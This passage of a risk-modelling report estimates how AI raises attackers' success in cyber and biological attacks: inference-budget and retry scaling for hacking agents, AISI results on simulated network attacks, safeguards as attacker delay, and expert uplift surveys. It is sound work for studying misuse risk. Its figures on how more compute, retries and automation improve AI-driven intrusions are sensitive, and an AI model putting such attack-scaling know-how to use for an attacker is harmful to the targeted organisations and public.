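### Spending on AI agents

The effect of more money is easier to study when the attacker is an AI agent, because a tester can run the same agent on the same task with a bigger inference budget. This budget is the amount of computing the attacker uses to run an AI model on a task, measured in dollars or tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes).

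For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the security company Irregular to test models with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, far more than evaluators usually allow. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models from November 2025 gained more from the long runs than older models, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the full limit cost around $10.

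AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A straight line in doublings through those two points is

success rate = 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(budget / 2 million tokens)

On this line, the elasticity of success to budget is 7.8 divided by the success rate in percentage points. A 1% larger budget therefore raises the success rate by about 1.6% of its current value at the low end, where the rate is about 5%, and by 0.26% at the high end, where it is about 30%.

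An attacker with a fixed sum to spend gets more from one longer attempt than from several short ones when the elasticity is above 1, and less when it is below 1. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the 2-million-token attempts take 40 million tokens per success and the 50-million-token attempts take 167 million. AISI and Irregular found this general pattern on difficult tasks, where the cost per success fell and then rose as budgets grew. The calculation assumes that a failed attempt uses up tokens but does the attacker no other harm, and it doesn't help with tasks that short attempts can never solve.

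Gains look larger when measured by task difficulty. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens instead of 2 million. The tasks it could solve half the time went from ones that take a human expert 3.1 hours to ones that take 10.5 hours.

#### Trying again

Attackers can also spend money on retries. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. An agent running on a freely available model attempted 36 hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students and solved 58% on the first try. The best use of the extra computing raised that to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

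Wei and colleagues compared five ways to use the budget, including simple retries, longer attempts, and having the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Revising the instructions worked best. None of the five methods needed outside expertise, so the researchers argue that unsophisticated attackers could benefit too.

Returns diminished here as well. Across a set of tasks, the success rate after k tries often follows a curve of the form

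success rate ≈ exp(−c × k^(−b))

where b and c are positive numbers fitted to the data. The first few retries pick off the tasks that were nearly within reach, and what remains is harder.

Retries require a target that the attacker can reset or that exists in many identical copies, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. A live system may lock an account or block an address after a few failures, which leaves the attacker with something closer to a single try. With a small budget, most of the gains that Wei and colleagues found are available only against targets that allow retries.

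Being able to make more attempts can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success. Crosley (2026), in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, calculates that an agent with a 30% chance per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent and the target doesn't change. For an agent with a 10% chance per attempt, the figure is 65%. Modellers also have to avoid double-counting retries. Ten attempts at 30% give three expected successes, but breaking into the same network three times doesn't do three times the harm. If all the retries target one victim, it is better to enter them as a single attempt with a 97% chance of success.

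#### Which model the attacker can get

AISI also tests models on whole attacks. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to the April 2026 results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

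Weaker models get less from the same budget. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The gap between models was larger on Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A better model can therefore raise the estimated chance of success suddenly, while a bigger budget for the same model raises it more gradually.

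Prices are low enough that budget makes little difference between the attacker tiers. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With two downloadable models, it cost an estimated $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro). None of these models finished "The Last Ones". Crosley estimates from list prices that a Mythos Preview run would have cost a few hundred dollars. RAND's weakest attacker, with up to $1,000, could pay for 11 runs with Opus, and probably a couple with Mythos Preview if Anthropic had made it publicly available.

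"The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agent starts inside the network. The same money would presumably buy less against a company with active defenders. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests.

### How long attackers keep going

Time matters more than equipment money in Righetti's model, although it has no factor of its own there. It enters through the laboratory success rate, which depends on how long people try before they give up. Righetti describes this with a perseverance curve:

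fraction still trying after t months = t^(−γ)

The curve starts with people who put in at least one month. The best guess for γ is 1, so the number of people halves with each doubling of that time. The 90% range for γ is 0.5 to 1.55, which means 35% to 70% remain after each doubling.

Righetti based the curve partly on case studies of 13 plots to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives. He also surveyed experts and forecasters, and checked the result against how long people stick to diets and New Year's resolutions. The case studies have biases in both directions. Police ended many of the plots, so some of the plotters might have persisted longer, but people who quietly gave up after a month probably never appeared in the records.

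The survey also asked how likely someone with a STEM bachelor's degree would be to make a virus after a given amount of work. The median answers were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining them with the perseverance curve gives a rough reconstruction of where successes come from, if nobody succeeds in under three months:

| When the attacker stops | Share of attackers | Chance of laboratory success | Contribution to the tier's success rate |
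|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0 |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| After 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |

The total is 0.97%, close to the model's 1%. People who last at least six months make up 16% of the tier but 87% of its successes. Righetti's own calculation gives 85%, with 63% coming from those who last at least a year.

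#### What faster work is worth

The curve also gives an estimate of the effect of AI that speeds up the work. If every stage takes half as long, someone who gives up after three months gets as far as someone who used to give up after six, and 2^γ times as many people last three months as last six. The same ratio holds for any length of time and its double, so the tier has 2^γ times as many successes.

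In general, making the work k times as fast multiplies the number of successes by k^γ, where γ is the elasticity of successes with respect to speed. At Righetti's best guess for γ, doubling the speed doubles the successes; over his range, it multiplies them by between 1.4 and 2.9. Successes rise smoothly and fairly strongly with speed, at least until AI speeds up the work so much that people who stop after a month start to succeed.

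But working faster can raise attackers' chance of success only so far. If people with a STEM bachelor's degree never exceed the 7% chance that the survey gives for a year's work, then giving them all the equivalent of a year raises their success rate only to 7%. The "AI Lab Coach" threshold requires 11% within three months. An AI system could reach it only if it made success possible for people who would otherwise have failed however long they tried, or if the chance of success keeps climbing well after the first year. Righetti likewise thinks that a large uplift would have to reach people who stop after three to six months, which he considers a high bar.

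He gives all three tiers the same curve, which has some support from the survey. People with PhDs may well persist for longer because they have more reason to expect success, in which case they would account for more of the baseline risk. He stops the curve at two years because the tiers then begin to overlap. Someone with a bachelor's degree who spends longer than that learning laboratory biology could get a PhD instead.

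### Time lost to safeguards

If attackers give up as the work drags on, slowing them down should reduce the risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into an uplift model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This one is for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices do large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

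The risk in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the harm per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after investing time t. The integral is the average chance of success, weighted by how many people give up at each point. It does the same job as the last column of the table above.

The developer calculates R with no AI assistant and again with the safeguarded one, and the difference is the uplift. (The printed formula for the first case contains the success curve for an assistant without safeguards, evidently by mistake.) Safeguards enter through p(t). Hired testers measure how much time the safeguards cost someone who is seeking harmful help, including time lost when the developer bans an account. The developer then shifts the success curve to the right by that amount:

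p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, Q is the number they would make per day without obstacles, and E(r) is the extra time. An attacker who used to reach a given chance of success on day 60 now reaches it on day 60 plus the delay.

The number of attempts is assumed to stay fixed, so lost time only lowers the chance of success, because more people give up before they get far enough. In reality, some people might never start, which would reduce the number of attempts too. A developer who ignored this would overstate the remaining risk.

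On Righetti's perseverance curve, a third of attackers last three months. If an attack takes that long and 10% of those who last succeed, 3.3% of all attackers succeed. Safeguards that add three months cut this to 1.7%, while safeguards that add a week cut it only to 3.1%. If the attack already takes nine months, adding three months reduces successes by a quarter instead of a half. The reduction depends on the delay relative to the whole project, so the same safeguard does more against a quick attack than a slow one.

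With the shifted curve, the formula can give a negative uplift when the delay is longer than the time the assistant saves, as though access to the assistant left the attacker worse off. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant and continue without it, so the real uplift should level off near zero. Clymer and colleagues assume instead that novices make all the requests they would have made anyway. They also assume that the assistant matters only because it saves time, which leaves out people who would never succeed without it.

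Slow projects also give the developer time to react. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the safeguards failed completely at a chosen moment, and risk took three months to cross the developer's limit because new attempts needed time to develop. That figure depends on example inputs, and an attack that needs only a few days of help would not give the developer that long to react.

### Larger groups

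More people could raise the number of attacks, the chance that each succeeds, or the damage each does. Studies of terrorism suggest that the main effect is on the number of attacks.

*The Nature of the Beast* (Asal and Rethemeyer, 2008) compared the number of people killed by 395 terrorist organisations between 1998 and 2005. Larger organisations killed more people. Ideology, control of territory and links to other groups also predicted the number of deaths, while an organisation's age and state sponsorship did not.

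The number of people a group kills depends on how often it attacks and how many people each attack kills. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied these separately, using attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008. Groups attacked more often as they grew and gained experience, but their attacks did not become deadlier, and a very deadly attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a large one. In the risk equation, more staff therefore increases attempts per attacker but not harm per success. Part of the link between size and attack frequency runs the other way, because attacks also help a group grow.

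Most of those attacks involved guns and bombs, which don't need a team of specialists. For less conventional weapons, Righetti cites a database of 581 terrorist attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Overall, 45% succeeded, but only 21 of the 82 attempts by individuals did (26%). Excluding individuals leaves a success rate of 48%, nearly twice as high.

The advantage of having more people disappears for biological agents. Individuals obtained an agent in 10 of 48 attempts (21%), and everyone else did in 16 of 82 (20%). The numbers are small, obtaining an agent is still far from using it, and failed attempts are less likely to be recorded in such a database. Still, these figures give no sign that more people make a biological attempt more likely to succeed, and Aum's experience is consistent with that.

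One reason may be that groups get caught sooner. In a US study that Righetti cites, lone attackers averaged 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, and 80% lasted more than a year. Groups averaged 370 days, and half lasted more than a year. For a year-long project, a group would therefore need to be 1.6 times as good at the work as a lone attacker to offset its greater chance of arrest. Righetti notes that it is unclear how much illegal activity took place during those days, so the true penalty for working in a group could be quite different.

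### AI in place of staff

AI may let one person do the work of a group without accomplices. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, a group of about ten professionals succeeds about 13 times a year. The comparison is loose because the targets and methods differ, but the criminal was working at roughly the scale SaferAI estimates for the whole group.

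Later in 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI automated 80–90% of the operations, according to the online summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. This was therefore a case of AI reducing the number of people a strong attacker needed, rather than giving an amateur the capacity of a team.

If people do only the part of the work that AI can't, their effective number is

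effective staff = people / (1 − share of the work AI does)

If AI automates 80% of the work, each person does the work of five. At 90% each does the work of ten, and at 95% the work of twenty. The estimate is therefore not very sensitive to automation when AI does a small part of the work, but extremely sensitive when little is left for people to do. If a modeller is unsure whether the figure is 80% or 95%, their estimate of effective staff could be off by a factor of four.

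A more recent case suggests that building an exploit may take little human time. Crosley describes a session from an Anthropic report of September 2026 in which a researcher had a downloadable model build a working exploit from the public details of a software fix. The session took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and would have cost $20.40. At that rate, one person could supervise 24 such sessions in an eight-hour day. But this was a single successful session run by a professional, and a less skilled criminal might need far more than 20 minutes or fail entirely.

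The work that remains can also be the hardest to staff. When AISI tested its own research platform, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. But Crosley recounts that in the same project's review of the platform's code, AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important findings. An attacker with plenty of AI labour but no such engineers could still waste most of that labour.

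These cases make headcount a poor way to define a cyber tier. RAND's OC3 level assumes ten experienced professionals, and a lone operator with a good AI agent might match their output with only the budget and infrastructure of OC1 or OC2. The modeller can leave this person in the lower tier and record the improvement as uplift, or move them up to OC3. Doing both would count the AI's help twice. Leaving them in the lower tier is cleaner, because the baseline still describes what the person could do without AI.

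It would also help to replace the single number with separate estimates of how much work the attackers can get done, what expertise they have, and how many people know about the plot. AI greatly increases the amount of work attackers can do and adds some expertise, but it doesn't increase the number of people who know. A lone attacker might therefore get as much done as a group while still being less likely to be arrested. Monitored AI services raise the chance of arrest somewhat, since the provider can report suspicious users to the police, but a model running on the attacker's own computer does not.

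For now, biological attacks require someone to do the laboratory work by hand. An AI system can replace an adviser more easily than a laboratory worker, so the number of people involved still matters more than it does in attacks that need no manual work.

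## Do experts give different uplift figures for different attackers?

Experts have given very few separate figures for how much AI would help skilled and unskilled attackers, even though most of the numbers in the biological and cyber models come from expert judgement. They have given separate figures for how often each group would succeed without AI, and they mostly agree that skill makes a large difference. For the effect of AI, experts in the main biology surveys estimated how much it would raise the total risk, and the cyber models used a language model in place of experts in every scenario but one.

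### Baseline success, uplift and risk share

An expert who thinks a PhD biologist is 20 times as likely as a novice to make a virus is comparing the two tiers' baseline chances of success. Neither this comparison nor an estimate of total risk shows which tier AI would help more (its uplift) or which causes more of the expected harm (its risk share).

Suppose weak attackers account for a fraction w of baseline risk, and AI multiplies the risk from weak attackers by U_weak and the risk from strong ones by U_strong. Total risk then rises by a factor of

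R = w × U_weak + (1 − w) × U_strong

An expert who supplies only R has given one equation with two unknowns, or three if w is uncertain as well. If w is 25%, close to the baseline share of the two lower tiers in Righetti's model, a fivefold rise in total risk could come about in very different ways:

| Who benefits from AI | Weak attackers' uplift | Strong attackers' uplift | Weak attackers' share of risk afterwards |
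|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak attackers | 17-fold | None | 85% |
| Everyone equally | 5-fold | 5-fold | 25% |
| Only strong attackers | None | 6.3-fold | 5% |

### A fivefold rise in total risk

The largest survey of experts on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The main result was that the median expert estimate rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

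Neither figure is broken down by type of attacker. The total also includes accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so some of the baseline risk involves no attacker.

Some of the institute's 13 scenarios do specify who benefits. In one, AI enables 50% of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. This is lower than the median of 1.5% for AI getting a good score on a virology test, which is odd because the influenza scenario sounds much more dangerous. The gap is small and could easily be noise, but respondents may have assumed that an AI system with expert-level troubleshooting skills would help trained biologists as well as non-experts.

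The 1.5% estimate was conditional on AI matching the virologists on the test, which most respondents did not expect until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If we take the forecasts at face value, the median expert's estimate should now be 1.5%, unless such an early result would make experts doubt that the test measures anything dangerous.

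About 78% of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. About 3% of the people invited took part, and those who agreed to spend hours on the survey may worry about the subject more than their colleagues do.

### What experts said about each tier without AI

The institute did split some of its questions by expertise. Righetti, who used the answers to set his model's inputs, reports the results for attackers without help from AI:

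| Question | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM bachelors |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success, allowing for people who give up | About 11% | About 1% |
| Intent rate, per million people a year | 1 to 100 | 0.01 to 100 |
| How long attackers keep trying | Nearly the same as for non-experts | Nearly the same as for experts |

Righetti's figures for obtaining restricted DNA cover only people with a STEM bachelor's degree. The median expert thought about 10% of them could obtain it even if companies had no legal duty to screen orders. A large cluster of experts gave much higher figures, and some of them cited private tests of the screening system. None of these questions compares lone attackers with groups.

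Respondents' estimates of laboratory success for a single tier span several orders of magnitude, even after Righetti sets aside the most extreme answers. Yet many respondents estimated that PhDs would succeed more than ten times as often as STEM bachelors, especially when attackers put in less than six months of work. Experts can disagree about how hard the work is and still agree about how much training helps. For example, if one expert gives PhDs a 30% chance of success and bachelors 2%, and another gives them 0.3% and 0.02%, both expect PhDs to succeed 15 times as often.

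Experts only need to agree on the ratio of uplift between attacker tiers to estimate each tier's share of the risk, so the order of the tiers is more reliable than the wide spread in their answers suggests.

The only earlier numerical estimate Righetti found shows the same pattern. *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse* (Rose et al., 2024) reports an assessment in which 12 experts gave novices a 0–5% chance of success and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. These ranges match the bands for "remote chance" and "likely" on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, so the experts may have chosen categories rather than estimated numbers.

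By those figures, skilled people are at least 11 times as likely to succeed, and 26 times as likely at the midpoints. But their estimated chance of success is five to seven times the survey's 11%, probably in part because the survey figure allows for people who give up early.

In the survey, both experts and superforecasters thought PhDs were orders of magnitude more likely than other people to attempt an attack. Righetti found some of the answers unreasonably high and suspected that respondents had misread the question. He therefore gave the survey less weight than historical comparisons and settled on a tenfold difference.

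### How the reviewers changed Righetti's tiers

Righetti then asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review the model and enter their own numbers. They gave a low and a high value for every factor at each tier, then an overall estimate that could differ from the one the model implied. Their medians were close to his, but they had read his draft, including his estimates and reasons, before giving their own, so the agreement is weaker support for his numbers than independent estimates would have been.

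Where the group medians did differ from his, most of the differences concerned particular tiers:

| Factor | Righetti | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people in the "others" tier | 100–400 million | Superforecasters: 60–250 million |
| Operational success, "others" | 10–70% | Experts: 5.5–40%; superforecasters also lower |
| Intent rate of STEM bachelors, per million a year | 0.003–0.3 | Superforecasters: 0.01–1 |
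| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | Same for every tier | Both groups: differs by tier |

The lower operational success rate makes little difference. If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, it reduces the "others" tier's share of baseline risk from 6% to about 4%.

Intent matters more. The median superforecaster gave higher rates for every tier, which would not change the shares if the increases were proportional. If only the rate for STEM bachelors tripled, their baseline share would rise from 19% to 42%, but PhDs would still have the largest share, at 54%.

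The written comments show a deeper disagreement than the medians do, because reviewers disputed even the direction of the difference between tiers. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, for example because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. Another objected to giving people without STEM degrees a rate 30 times lower than that of PhDs, while yet another thought it extremely unlikely that anyone without a STEM background would make a meaningful attempt. The PhDs' lead in the baseline estimates depends on which view is right.

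The last row of the table changes the model's structure by letting the chance of an epidemic affect the shares. One reviewer pointed out that a biologist is more likely to choose a dangerous virus and to grow it properly. If releases by the two lower tiers were half as likely to cause an epidemic as releases by PhDs, the PhDs' baseline share would rise from 74% to 85%. In the "AI Lab and Ops Coach" scenario, it would rise from 21% to 35%, with STEM bachelors still ahead at 50%. The two tiers would tie in that scenario if a PhD's release were about 2.8 times as likely to cause an epidemic as a STEM bachelor's.

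#### What the reviewers expected AI to do

The reviewers also entered ranges for each tier in the AI scenarios, which makes this the nearest thing in biology to an elicitation of uplift by tier. Righetti plots more detailed results in an appendix, but he discusses only the totals:

| Median estimate | Without AI | AI Lab and Ops Coach | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus, Righetti | 89,000 | 981,000 | 11-fold |
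| People able to make a virus, six experts | 75,000 | 350,000 | 4.7-fold |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7-fold |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, six experts | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3-fold |

The experts expected less than half the uplift that Righetti did on both measures. The scenario stipulates that AI enables an extra 10% of people with STEM bachelor's degrees to make a virus in a trial. If Righetti's other figures are right, this tier alone should add about 570,000 capable people. The experts' total of 350,000 implies that they doubted one of those figures, or doubted that success in a trial would carry over to real attackers.

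The same six experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled, but their median for expected deaths rose only 1.4-fold, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. The median for each question can come from a different expert, so dividing one median by another may not match any one expert's view of uplift.

Reviewers also differed on whether AI would change anyone's intent, a change that accounts for nearly half of the increase in Righetti's scenario. One expected attempts to rise in every tier, perhaps most among STEM bachelors. Three others considered raising the intent rates but decided that was too speculative.

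### Predictions that a trial could check

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports on a rare set of uplift forecasts that were tested. The forecasts come from a second survey by the institute, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the results of the novice trial by Hong and colleagues were known, the institute asked them what share of the novices would finish the core laboratory tasks, with and without AI.

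| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All respondents' median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The samples were small, but this order held in more than three quarters of the simulated resamples that Parry and colleagues ran.

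Virologists do better on the ratio. They greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the modest improvement that Hong and colleagues estimated by pooling all the tasks. This could be luck, since the uncertainty around that estimate is wide enough to include the superforecasters' ratio as well, and these are again ratios of medians. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the group that best estimates baseline success also best estimates uplift.

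The respondents overestimated how much AI would help novices, whereas in the earlier survey they had expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a virology test. Both mistakes would follow from treating test scores and practical help as more closely linked than they were in 2025.

#### How the result changed their view of risk

Before seeing the trial's results, the median respondent gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, after seeing the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 didn't change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but this can't all be attributed to the trial, because respondents had by then seen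 one another's forecasts.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial best lowered their estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%. They had started a little lower than the rest, but the difference was small compared with the range of estimates. Knowing how novices perform in a laboratory evidently isn't enough to determine how likely an outbreak is.

Respondents also expected little change in later versions of the trial. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial. These forecasts, especially the one for 2030, may be unreliable, because forecasters badly misjudged the pace of AI progress on the virology test.

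### A risk share hidden in the answers

Nobody asked these respondents what share of the risk comes from novices, but some of their answers imply one. The institute asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which more novices succeed with AI. If total risk is a fixed amount from everything else plus an amount proportional to novices' success rate, then

risk = a + b × novice success rate

The median answers were 0.3% when 5% of novices succeed, 0.7% when 25% do, and 1.3% when 50% do. The first two answers give a = 0.2% and b = 0.02 percentage points of risk for each percentage point of success. The resulting line predicts 1.2% for the third, close to the median answer of 1.3%.

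| Novices who succeed | Median outbreak risk | Risk on the line | Part due to novices | Implied novice share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 71% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 83% |

The pattern is much the same in Righetti's estimates, where the two lower tiers together account for 26% of the risk at baseline and 79% in his main scenario. In the institute's first survey, the risk rose by 0.95 percentage points when half of non-experts could make influenza, which again comes to about 0.02 points of risk per percentage point of success.

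Novices' baseline share of the risk is the less certain part of this reconstruction. Starting from the revised median of 0.2% instead of 0.3% puts that share above 60%. In the first survey, it is about 6% if respondents assumed a 1% success rate and about 35% if they assumed 5%. Novices' share after a large uplift depends much less on these assumptions, and is roughly 80% or more when half of novices succeed.

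The estimate may still be too high because the calculation attributes all of the extra risk to novices. A respondent could reasonably take a large improvement among novices as a sign that AI would help trained biologists too. The match with Righetti's estimate isn't independent evidence, since he drew on the first survey for his inputs and recruited his superforecasters from it.

### Uplift for skilled attackers

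Experts do make general statements about how uplift differs by tier. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment. Both can be true because the risk that AI adds depends on the attacker's baseline as well as the uplift. The review gives no figures for more or less capable attackers, but recommends that evaluators report uplift separately by level of expertise.

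The OpenAI planning experiment that Walsh used measured uplift separately for 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the PhDs and by 0.25 points for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the results don't support the assumption that novices always gain most. The institute's trial survey doesn't allow this comparison because its questions about uplift covered only novices.

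### Human and simulated experts in the cyber models

SaferAI's cyber models contain an uplift estimate for each of RAND's five levels, but human experts provided estimates for only one. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted estimated only the scenario of ransomware against small firms. Every comparison between levels, including the finding that uplift follows no steady trend, therefore depends on estimates from a language model. One human expert checked the model's figures for implausible values.

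Only the ransomware scenario allows a comparison between the simulated experts' estimates and the human experts' estimates. For probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the humans on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts therefore expected a much larger rise in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

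The gap gets so large because the risk equation multiplies three quantities: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker and harm per success. If a simulated expert's estimates are 50% below a human's on each quantity, the product is eight times lower. If they are 70% below on each, it is 37 times lower.

#### Why quantities spread more

The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities, and more so as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that one explanation is that a probability can't exceed 100%. If an attacker already passes a step 58% of the time, an expert can raise that at most 1.7-fold. The number of ransomware groups has no such limit, so two experts who both expect a big effect could name 20 and 200. Another possible explanation is that experts are unsure what solving a very hard benchmark task would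 mean for real attacks.

Experts can presumably also use a hacking puzzle more easily to estimate the chance of completing a technical step than to estimate how many people will take up crime. That number depends on money, policing and how criminals find partners, and a cybersecurity specialist may know little about any of these.

The close agreement on probabilities offers limited reassurance, because experts estimated individual steps and small differences compound across an attack. If the simulated experts' estimates were 6% too low at each of five steps, they would underestimate the attack's overall chance of success by 27%.

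The 100% ceiling on probabilities also explains why biology experts can disagree so much about a novice's chance of making a virus. When the true figure might be 1% or 0.01%, the ceiling is too far away to keep their estimates close together. The estimates therefore vary more like estimates of a quantity with no upper limit than like estimates of the chance of passing one step in a computer break-in.

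#### Whether the simulated experts distort the tiers

If the simulated experts understated every tier's uplift by the same factor, the ranking of tiers would not change. But no one has compared them with human experts on the other eight scenarios, and there is some reason to expect an uneven bias. Their estimates of quantities tend to be low, so they should understate uplift most where AI mainly increases the number of attacks. This is the case in the amateur phishing scenario, which already has the largest uplift. Human experts might therefore estimate a bigger advantage for amateurs than the published models show.

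The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps only because five characters played by one model vary less than nine people do. They sometimes gave a lower uplift for a more capable AI system, although the prompt specified that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could.

Human experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they should if they recognised that others disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some held unusual views with no more doubt than anyone else. Their stated ranges are therefore a poor guide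 to how much experts disagree.

### Are the tiers further apart than the experts?

For each quantity, one can set the difference between tiers beside the disagreement about a single tier:

| Quantity | Difference between tiers | Disagreement about one tier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success without AI | PhDs 11 to 26 times as likely as less skilled people | Several orders of magnitude |
| Operational success without AI | PhDs 2.6 times as likely in Righetti's model | Sevenfold within the reviewing experts' median range for "others" |
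| Intent rate | PhDs 10 times as high in Righetti's model, more in the survey | Up to 10,000-fold for STEM bachelors |
| Cyber uplift | No steady trend | Over tenfold between human and simulated experts |

In every row of the table, experts disagree more about a single tier than the tiers differ from each other. The ranking for laboratory success still holds, because experts who disagree about the level tend to agree that PhDs do much better. The ranking for intent is less secure, because the reviewers could not agree on whether technical training makes an attack more or less likely.

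The published estimates are barely enough to compare uplift across attackers. In biology, the published totals don't show how much the experts thought AI would help each tier of attacker. In cyber, the human and simulated experts differed more than tenfold over how much AI would increase the harm from one kind of attacker using one method against one kind of target. A disagreement that large could easily hide a twofold or threefold difference in uplift between an amateur and a state.

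## What if stronger attackers do more damage and all attackers adapt?

Even with perfect expert estimates, a model that combines them badly could rank the wrong attackers first. Righetti gives every tier the same death toll per epidemic, Sandberg and Nelson treat the steps of an attack as independent, and most risk models hold attackers' choices fixed. Each simplification can reverse the ranking of tiers. In Righetti's main scenario, PhD biologists would again be the largest source of risk if their epidemics killed about three times as many people as those of other attackers. Multiplying average success rates can understate the risk from a weak tier that includes a few capable people, and averaging over methods understates the harm attackers can do when they pick the best one.

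### How much deadlier a PhD's attack would have to be

Righetti uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, whoever starts it. In the "AI Lab and Ops Coach" scenario, STEM bachelors release a virus about 2.8 times as often as PhDs. PhDs would therefore cause as many expected deaths as STEM bachelors if a PhD's epidemic killed 2.8 times as many people on average, or about 7.1 million. If it killed 3.7 times as many, PhDs would account for half of all expected deaths.

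Smaller differences are enough if they occur together, because expected harm is the chance of an epidemic multiplied by its death toll. If a PhD's release were 70% more likely to start an epidemic, and the epidemic killed 70% more people, the expected harm from each release would be 2.9 times as high.

A difference of this size is plausible. Righetti notes that some of the most worrying viruses are much harder to make than influenza, so skilled attackers have more to choose from. If only PhDs could make the more dangerous virus in his virus discovery scenario, their expected harm per release would rise sixfold, and they would account for 62% of expected deaths after uplift.

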